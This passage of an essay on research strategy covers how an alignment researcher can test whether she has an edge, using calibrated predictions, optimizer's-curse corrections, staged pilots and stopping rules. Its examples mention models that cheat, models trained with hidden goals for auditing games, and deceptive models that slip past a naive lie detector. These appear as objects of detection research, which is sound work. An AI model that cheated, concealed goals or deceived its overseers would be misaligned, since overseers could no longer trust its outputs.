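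Busy people may not read the evidence for an unusual view properly. Lewis passes on a remedy suggested by Pablo Stafforini, in which the person who holds the view and a sceptic hire an expert to study it. If the expert moves significantly towards the view, the sceptic pays the fee. Otherwise, the person who holds the view pays. Someone who wouldn't accept this bet for a fee she can afford probably doesn't expect the expert to agree with her.

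When an argument fails to persuade experts, Lewis finds it suspiciously convenient to conclude that they can't follow it or dislike outsiders. That explanation is sometimes right, as Radford Neal's long wait for statisticians to adopt Hamiltonian Monte Carlo suggests, but a researcher who relies on it should be able to show gains like his.

Someone who hears about an idea may do the work first. A researcher with an ability edge loses little by describing her idea, because her listeners still lack the skill or the equipment. A researcher with an information edge may lose it in one conversation. She can choose people who have no time to compete with her, or agree in advance to share the work. She can also start with a question that doesn't reveal the answer, such as asking a specialist what he would expect a model's internal activity to do just before the model cheats. If he describes the shift,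 he already knew about it. The engineer would need her employer's permission to show the records to outsiders, so she should probably begin with the company's own specialists.

If someone else gets the result first, the field still has it, perhaps sooner. A researcher who mainly wants a working detector loses little, but a doctoral student who needs a publication may have lost a year.

### Predictions and precedents

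Insiders can all be wrong, so it also helps to make predictions that experiments will settle. The researcher writes down a probability for each of several results, with a date, and has someone who doesn't share her view do the same. If she has an edge, she should score better than people who lack her data or skill. Without that comparison, a good score may only mean the questions were easy.

A few predictions are weak evidence of an edge. Suppose a researcher and a colleague disagree about ten unrelated results and she is right about seven. That outcome is only 2.3 times as likely if she wins 70 per cent of such disagreements in the long run as it is if she wins half. For 14 wins out of 20, the ratio is about five. Ten disagreements can still reveal serious overconfidence, for example if she expected to win nine and won four.

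Yudkowsky once bet $25 at even odds that physicists would never find the Higgs boson, after they had ruled out 90 per cent of the masses it might have had. He lost, concluded that he had underrated theoretical physics and stopped making such bets. He thinks people should learn a lot from a single result when they have few others. This is sensible if their earlier opinion rested on general impressions, as his did, but less sensible if they already have twenty scored predictions.

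Predictions can also test the wrong thing. The engineer may correctly predict ten times in a row that activity will shift before a model cheats, and still be wrong that a detector would be useful, because of the false alarms specialists might warn her about. At least some of her predictions should therefore concern the step that critics doubt most. Here, she could predict how often the detector will raise a false alarm on honest but uncertain answers, then check the prediction with a pilot.

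When a question will take years to settle, a researcher has to judge her claim to an edge by the track record of people who made the same claim before. A neuroscientist who believes her training gives her an edge in alignment could list the earlier neuroscientists who made that claim and count how many produced something that others went on to use. She should take the names from a source that recorded them before anybody knew how they would fare, such as a list of grant recipients or a fellowship cohort, because from memory she will mostly recall successes.

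If two of the twelve succeeded, the success rate is 17 per cent, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anything from about 5 to 45 per cent. The rate also depends on whom she counts. Yudkowsky's complaint about modesty applies if she puts herself among everyone who ever felt they had an insight. But if she narrows the group to neuroscientists who studied empathy, can program and have worked with language models, she may be the only member. A reasonable compromise is to define the group by features an outsider could check, and to choose those features before looking at the results. She can then raise or lower the rate for facts that pass the independence test, such as having data that none of the twelve had.

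### Why the keenest person is usually too optimistic

Even a researcher whose estimates are as often too low as too high will tend to overrate the direction she chooses. Smith and Winkler (2006) called this the *optimizer's curse*. If she has three worthless ideas and picks the one she rates highest, that rating will on average be too high by about 0.85 times the typical size (standard deviation) of her errors. The expected overestimate grows as she compares more ideas.

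The same thing happens when many people judge one direction. If 20 people estimate the value of a worthless direction, and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest estimate will on average be about 1.9 standard deviations too high. The person who made it is the most likely to pursue the direction. She may have reasoned as carefully as the other 19, and she will feel as if she has seen something they missed.

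In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider what happens when any member of a group can act alone. If each of 20 people has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that a worthless direction deserves a year's work, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pursue it. Usually the field loses only that person's year, which it can tolerate because the same variety of opinion also gets good ideas tried.

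The unilateralist's curse is more serious when the act could harm everyone. Bostrom and his co-authors give the example of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most think it too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and reveals the discovery at a conference. Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people in such a group share their evidence and reasons if they can, and otherwise lean towards what the group as a whole would decide. An alignment researcher should do the same with a direction that might make dangerous systems easier to build, because her colleagues may have left it alone on purpose.

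To correct for the optimizer's curse, Smith and Winkler recommend pulling each estimate towards the average for options of the same kind. In a simple case,

corrected estimate = m + w(x − m), with w = τ² / (τ² + σ²),

where x is the researcher's estimate, m is the average value of such directions, τ is how widely their true values vary and σ is the typical size of her errors. If τ and σ are equal, w is one half. With an average of zero, an estimate of 2 then becomes 1. If her errors are twice as large as the real variation, w is one fifth and the estimate becomes 0.4.

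That correction is enough when she is choosing among her own ideas, but not when other people have rated the same direction lower, because their ratings are further evidence against it. The table assumes that τ and σ are both 1 for everyone, that the average direction is worth zero, and that the keenest person's estimate is 2.

| People who judged the direction | Average estimate by the keenest if it is worthless | Corrected estimate if the keenest says 2 |
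|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 0.1 |

A person who knows only that she is keener on the direction than 19 equally good judges should therefore discard almost all of her enthusiasm. But she rarely knows how many people judged it, and the correction is smaller if some of them copied each other. If the others stayed away because they lacked the data or the means, and never assessed the idea, she can stop at 1.0.

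An information edge changes the result by making her errors smaller. If they are half the size of other people's, her estimate of 2 falls only to 1.6, or to about 0.8 if 19 others rated the direction lower. She can't just assume her errors are that small, since an overconfident person would assume the same. The best evidence would be a series of predictions on which she beat people who lacked her data.

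## Committing in stages, and judging someone else's claim

After correcting her estimates and questioning insiders, a researcher will often have a direction that is too doubtful for a year's work but too promising to drop. She can then run a pilot, a short trial, after agreeing on what result would end the project.

Suppose, with made-up figures, that the full project takes 12 months and that success would be worth 40 months of her best alternative work. Measuring value this way already accounts for her opportunity cost. If she commits outright, she needs a 30 per cent chance of success to break even. Correcting an overconfident forecast of 70 per cent leaves her with a 26 per cent chance. Her expected return is then 0.26 × 40 = 10.4 months for 12 months of work, an average loss of 1.6 months.

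Now suppose she first runs a one-month pilot that 80 per cent of good directions and 20 per cent of bad ones would pass. Of 100 such directions, 26 are good and 74 are bad, so about 21 good ones and 15 bad ones pass. She spends the 12 months only on a direction that passes, and 58 per cent of those are good. She can expect 8.3 months' worth of results after spending 1 month on the pilot and an average of 4.3 on the full project, a net gain of about 3 months.

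If the chance of success is p, committing outright is worth 40p − 12 months and piloting first is worth 24.8p − 3.4 months.

| Chance that the direction is good | Commit outright | Pilot first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | −7.6 | −0.7 | Neither |
| 19% | −4.4 | +1.3 | Pilot |
| 26% | −1.6 | +3.0 | Pilot |
| 49% | +7.6 | +8.8 | Pilot |
| 60% | +12.0 | +11.5 | Commit |

The engineer's chance was 11 per cent when she had her private signal but couldn't explain why others had left the direction alone. Even a pilot loses time at that point, so she should look for the explanation first.

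The pilot is the best choice when the chance of success is between about 14 and 57 per cent, so a researcher who can't tell whether her edge makes it 20 or 50 per cent doesn't need to settle that before she starts.

This range depends on how well the pilot screens out bad directions and how long it takes. If half of the bad directions passed, the gain at 26 per cent would fall from 3 months to 0.4 months. If the pilot took three months instead of one, the gain would fall to 1 month.

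### Two weeks and an objective test

Google DeepMind's interpretability team uses even shorter trials. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team tries to find out within two weeks whether a direction is working and drops it if there are no promising signs. Researchers set the time limit in advance and, when it expires, ideally talk to somebody outside the project. They may extend the trial once, with a new limit. The team calls two weeks ambitious and says slower work, such as designing new types of network, needs longer.

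By the end, the researchers should have a *proxy task*, an objective test that stands in for their real goal. The team considers a proxy task good if success would convince them that they had made progress towards that goal.

They had learned this from working on sparse autoencoders for much of 2024. They measured progress mostly by how accurately these tools could reconstruct a model's activity from a small number of features. New designs reduced the error, but nobody knew how small it had to be for the tools to be useful. They had hoped that sparse autoencoders would make any part of a model's activity readable, and they now think their first six months of work taught them little about whether the tools could.

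The team learned more from practical tests. The researchers had predicted that a detector built from these features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary detector, but this was mostly false. The features also worked poorly for making models forget things, though they worked well for finding facts about a model that nobody had thought to look for. The team then gave the method lower priority.

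Good and bad directions would pass about equally often in a pilot that measured only reconstruction error. A researcher who starts with a 26 per cent chance that the direction is good, then spends a month on such a pilot and passes it, still has about a 26 per cent chance.

An objective test can mislead too. The team's example is a lie detector that catches a model only when the model openly writes that it should lie. The detector would do very well on a test full of such admissions but miss real deception.

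### Testing the edge as well as the idea

A pilot can show that an idea works without showing that the researcher has an advantage, and the engineer needs to find out whether both are true. Specialists have warned her that a model's activity also shifts when it is honest but unsure, so a colleague could collect 100 episodes of cheating and 100 of honest uncertainty and give them to her without labels. They might agree beforehand that she must catch at least 60 of the cheating episodes and wrongly flag no more than five of the honest ones.

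Someone who hasn't seen her earlier records then works on the same episodes, also for two weeks. A third person tries the easiest alternative, having another AI model read the transcripts.

If only the engineer passes, she has evidence that the idea is good and that she has an edge. If the other person also passes, the idea looks good but her edge looks doubtful, and she has to ask again why nobody had pursued it. If reading transcripts works just as well, she doesn't need access to the model's internals. If the other person passes and she fails, she should probably hand the project to them. One contest between two people is weak evidence of who is better, but it takes little effort and could reveal a large difference.

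The DeepMind team praises a test of this kind in which researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and other researchers, who didn't know the goal, tried to find it. But the team also points out that the searchers' dataset included some obviously suspicious training documents, so some of them could succeed with what was essentially a clever search. It therefore helps to have a sceptic try to pass a pilot using simple shortcuts before anyone relies on it.

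The DeepMind team would relax its limits for groups like Jack Lindsey's at Anthropic. Lindsey's group supervised a project that began with the question of what a model's "Assistant" character is. The researchers tried things for a month or two without a clear goal before they found a pattern in the model's activity that seemed to correspond to the character. Until then, they couldn't set objective tests, such as whether strengthening the pattern made the model harder to trick. They might have found nothing if they had needed a test from the start.

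Anyone who believes she has an edge will be tempted to claim the same exemption. She should claim it before the pilot starts, and for a stated period, because if the pilot fails she will have a motive to decide that her case is special.

### Carrying on after bad news

People often ignore a result that should stop them. Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza (2007), in *Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit*, surveyed independent inventors whom experts had advised to give up. The advice was a good predictor of failure, but 29 per cent of the inventors kept spending money and 51 per cent kept spending time.

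Optimists spent 166 per cent more after the advice than pessimists did. Earlier spending also mattered. Inventors who had already spent $10,000 typically spent another $10,000. This may be partly because some inventions cost more to develop than others. But Adomdza (2004) similarly found in an earlier thesis, *Why Do Inventors Continue When Experts Say Stop?*, that among inventors who had sought advice from a Canadian agency, those who had put in more time were more likely to discount it.

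The inventors' overconfidence in their own judgement did not affect whether they carried on. A researcher may therefore have trouble stopping even if she has tested her forecasts and found them accurate.

Carrying on after a failed pilot can cancel the pilot's benefit. Suppose she starts with a 26 per cent chance and completes the full project after half of her failed pilots. Her expected gain falls from 3 months to 0.2. If she always carries on, she expects to lose 2.6 months, which is worse than never running the pilot. She can protect herself by letting somebody else decide whether she has passed, and by arranging her next project before she knows the result.

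Researchers also have reasons to persist. Lucas and Nordgren (2015) argue that people generally underestimate how much they gain by persisting with creative tasks, because the work feels hard and they take this as a sign that they are running out of ideas. A researcher in the second week of a pilot may be making this mistake. The pilot in the example would also lead the researcher to abandon one in five good directions.

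A fixed limit keeps her from giving up on a bad afternoon and from drifting on for a year. The DeepMind team adds that a researcher whose approach fails can spend another two weeks on a different approach to the same problem. She could do this several times, but she should include every attempt when she adds up the time spent on the problem.

### When a rival gives up

Other people's decisions to stop are evidence too. Moscarini and Squintani (2010), in *Competitive experimentation with private information*, model two firms racing for a prize that only one can win. Each has a private signal about the promise of the project and can see whether its rival is still in the race. It keeps going as long as

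b × E[ρ] > c,

where b is the value of the prize, E[ρ] is the expected rate at which the firm succeeds, and c is the cost of continuing. If success is worth 40 months and each month of work costs one, a firm should stop when its monthly chance of success falls below 2.5 per cent.

A rival firm that is still working probably has a good signal. Suppose signals are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and a rival with a signal below 4 would have left by now. A rival that is still there has a signal between 4 and 10, or 7 on average. If it now leaves, its signal must have been about 4. The remaining firm then thinks much less of the project, and if it was already close to giving up, it leaves at once and regrets not leaving earlier. Moscarini and Squintani call this the *survivor's curse*.

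A firm can also give up too soon. If it leaves long before its rival had planned to, the rival may have a strong enough signal to carry on, and the firm that left then learns that it quit too early. In an earlier version of their paper, Moscarini and Squintani (2007) concluded that firms with pessimistic signals can leave so early that society gets too little research, at least if it wants results soon.

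Moscarini and Squintani cite "fifth generation" computers, which were to rely on many processors working in parallel, as a real example of several teams abandoning the same line of research. Programmes in Japan, the United States, Britain and continental Europe took them up in the 1980s and dropped them in the early 1990s. This fits the survivor's curse, but the machines had also failed commercially, as everybody could see.

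A researcher whose rival quits should find out why. In the model, a firm's rate of success depends on the project's promise, which is the same for both firms, and on the firm's own efficiency. The rival's departure should lower her estimate of the project's promise, but not of her own efficiency. If he left because he lacked data that she has, she has little reason to quit too. If he had the data and the experiment failed, she should probably bring her next review forward.

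She should also be careful about taking reassurance from a rival who stays, since he may be staying partly because she is. When the curse occurs, the two firms together spend longer on a failing project than if they had shared their signals. Two research groups can avoid this by exchanging their pilot results.

### Why a field may want people on less likely approaches

A group may do best if some of its members work on something that none of them would choose for their own benefit. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can study it with X-rays, or guess and build models. X-rays give each chemist the better chance, so they all use X-rays, and Kitcher writes that "they are still working on the problem."

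In one version of Kitcher's model, the chance that a method succeeds with n people on it is

p(1 − e^(−kn)),

where p is its chance with unlimited people and k measures how quickly extra people help. Suppose there are 20 chemists and k is 0.2, and that p is 50 per cent for X-rays and 30 per cent for model-building. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods can't both succeed. If everyone uses X-rays, the chemists have a 49 per cent chance of finding the structure. If 11 use X-rays and 9 build models, they have a 70 per cent chance.

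Selfish chemists come close to this. Suppose each wants the prize for finding the structure, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. Some will switch to building models because they would compete with fewer people there. With these figures they settle at 14 and 6, which gives the group a 68 per cent chance of finding the structure.

In another version, a method achieves little until enough people work on it. If each method needs eight people to reach its full potential, a chemist who starts building models alone cuts her chance of the prize from 2.5 to 1.3 per cent. If four chemists switch together, each has a chance of about 3.8 per cent. The head of a laboratory can therefore open up a direction that a lone researcher would be right to avoid.

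The forum post *research motivations and the division of cognitive labor* questions whether researchers need selfish motives to choose a neglected area. Someone who only wanted to learn new things might also choose one, because more discoveries remain there.

A more serious limitation is that Kitcher's chemists already know how promising each method is, so they learn nothing from seeing that nobody is building models. In a real field, that neglect may be evidence that p is far below 30 per cent. A funder should therefore find out why researchers have left an approach alone before paying nine of them to try it.

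Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, uses a similar idea to explain why scientists give most of the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first and little to anyone close behind. He treats any reward system as a way of allocating resources among research programmes, and argues that the priority rule works well when a second success would add little to the first.

In practice, coming second isn't so bad. Kellogg Insight (2025) describes a study by Hill and Stein of more than 1,600 races to publish the structure of a protein. Papers that came second got 21 per cent fewer citations over five years, but were only 2.6 per cent less likely to be published. When coming second is this well rewarded, researchers have less reason to leave a crowded problem, so a funder who wants some of them to leave may have to pay them.

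Overconfident people can also help a group by breaking an information cascade. Bernardo and Welch (2001), in *On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs*, describe people they call entrepreneurs, who ignore the crowd and act on their own evidence, so others can learn from what they do. In the earlier example, two rejections started a cascade with odds of 4 to 1 against a direction. If two people with favourable signals then pursued it anyway, and everyone knew they were acting on their own evidence, the odds would return to even.

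The entrepreneurs are worse off for this because they make more mistakes and fail more often. A group can therefore have too many or too few of them, and the best proportion depends on the group's size, how overconfident the entrepreneurs are and how accurate people's private signals are.

But a field doesn't need anyone to be overconfident. A researcher can agree with the crowd that a direction will probably fail, run a pilot anyway and publish the result. Her colleagues will learn more from that result than from an overconfident person's choice.

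### Pursuing a direction without believing in it

Philosophers have asked whether it is rational to work on an idea one doesn't believe. Fleisher's *Rational Endorsement* describes Ellie, an entomologist who studies a moth with brightly coloured wings. Most of her colleagues think the colours warn predators that the moth is toxic. Ellie thinks this is more likely than not, but she takes up the theory that the moths use the colours to signal to each other, because hardly anybody is working on it. She defends the signalling theory in print and plans her research around it, though outside work she admits that she doesn't believe it.

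Fleisher uses *endorsement* for a researcher's commitment to a theory within her field. A researcher who endorses a theory defends it, reasons from it and doesn't drop it at the first contrary result. She must not know that the theory is false, and she must aim to help the field as a whole. Unlike belief, endorsement can be rational even when the theory is probably wrong, because one reason to endorse a theory can be that few other people are working on it. *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons* (Fleisher 2022) gives other reasons, such as that the theory is easy to test or suggests new experiments.

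Not everything that helps research counts as such a reason. A good sandwich shop near a laboratory might improve a scientist's thinking, but Fleisher doesn't count that as a scientific reason to endorse the laboratory's theory.

Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's work on stomach ulcers, which later won them a Nobel Prize, fits his account. When they began, most specialists blamed excess acid and had largely abandoned the idea of a bacterial cause in the 1950s. According to Fleisher's *Intellectual Courage and Inquisitive Reasons*, the two had promising early results, but the evidence as a whole was still against them. They were right to continue even if they should have put the chance that their hypothesis was true below one half.

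The distinction explains why the engineer should run the pilot even though, at 26 per cent, she should bet against her detector.

But endorsement conflicts with a plan to stop. Fleisher wants researchers to keep defending a theory when the evidence turns against it, because contrary evidence is sometimes misleading. The inventors who ignored expert advice could have said they were doing the same. *The rational inquirer* (2025) proposes a more cautious attitude. Someone who learns that an equally competent person disagrees should double-check her conclusion, but may meanwhile keep it as a hypothesis that guides her research. This attitude suits a pilot better, because she doesn't have to defend the hypothesis and can drop it on the agreed date.

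Endorsement can also mislead a funder, who may read Ellie's papers and assume she believes them. The funder should ask her how likely she thinks the theory is to be true, and promise not to reject her merely because her estimate is low.

### What a funder should ask for

Confidence is a poor guide to who has an advantage. *Entrepreneurial Success and Failure* presents a mathematical model in which people who start businesses tend to be more confident than people who don't, but those who succeed are less confident than those who fail. If the same is true of grant applicants, a funder who picks the most confident will tend to pick the wrong ones.

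A funder can ask for a fact about the applicant that passes the independence test. If the applicant says she has rare data, a specialist can inspect a sample in confidence. If she claims a rare skill, she can try a small task she hasn't seen before, alongside someone without her background. The funder should also ask her why others have left the direction alone, and then contact some of them.

An applicant should be able to say what she will do if she doesn't get the money. If that alternative is valuable, funding her means the field gives up that work as well as the money. She should also name the result that would make her stop. If she can't, the funder should expect her to ask for an extension.

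Reviewers can criticize a proposal without claiming its idea is false. *Sins of inquiry* (2022) treats a line of research as an attempt to ask and answer questions, and criticism of it as pointing out where it breaks the norms for doing so. For instance, a reviewer could object that no result of the planned experiment would answer the applicant's question.

Once an applicant has passed these checks, the funder can pay for a pilot instead of judging the whole project on paper. Suppose 20 applicants each have a 26 per cent chance of success. Funding 20 pilots, and then the full projects of the seven or so applicants who pass, takes about 105 months of work. The funder can expect about four successes, worth 166 months, for a net gain of about 61 months. If it funded all 20 full projects at once, it would lose 32 months. A fund such as the Alignment Project could do this by releasing part of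 each grant for a pilot and the rest only if the pilot succeeds.

It is hard to hire anyone for one month, so a funder who pays in stages may have to guarantee a few months' salary whatever the result. An applicant who needs to pass will also propose an easy test, so the funder should have a sceptical specialist set the pass mark.

The salary matters because a good bet for the funder can be a bad one for the researcher. Out of 100 grantees with a 26 per cent chance, 64 would fail the pilot and another 15 would fail later. The funder can accept this because the 21 successes justify the money spent on all 100. But a doctoral student gets only one attempt, and she will probably be among the 79 who fail. If the failure of a sensible pilot would end her career, she will either refuse to run one or try to hide the failure.

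A failed pilot is also worth more to the field than to the person who ran it. If a direction has an 11 per cent chance of success, the researcher loses an average of 0.7 months by running the pilot, so she is right to refuse. But the pilot will fail 73 per cent of the time, and if she publishes the failure and spares one other person the same month of work, that saves an average of 0.7 months, which roughly offsets her loss. If she spares two people, the field gains. A funder can reasonably pay for such a pilot on condition that she publishes the result.

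Sometimes the researcher wants to go ahead but the group has good reason to object. She may get more credit for a discovery made alone than for joining a team that needs her skills, or three others may already be running the same pilot. The unilateralist's curse also applies to pilots, since even a one-month trial could reveal a dangerous method.
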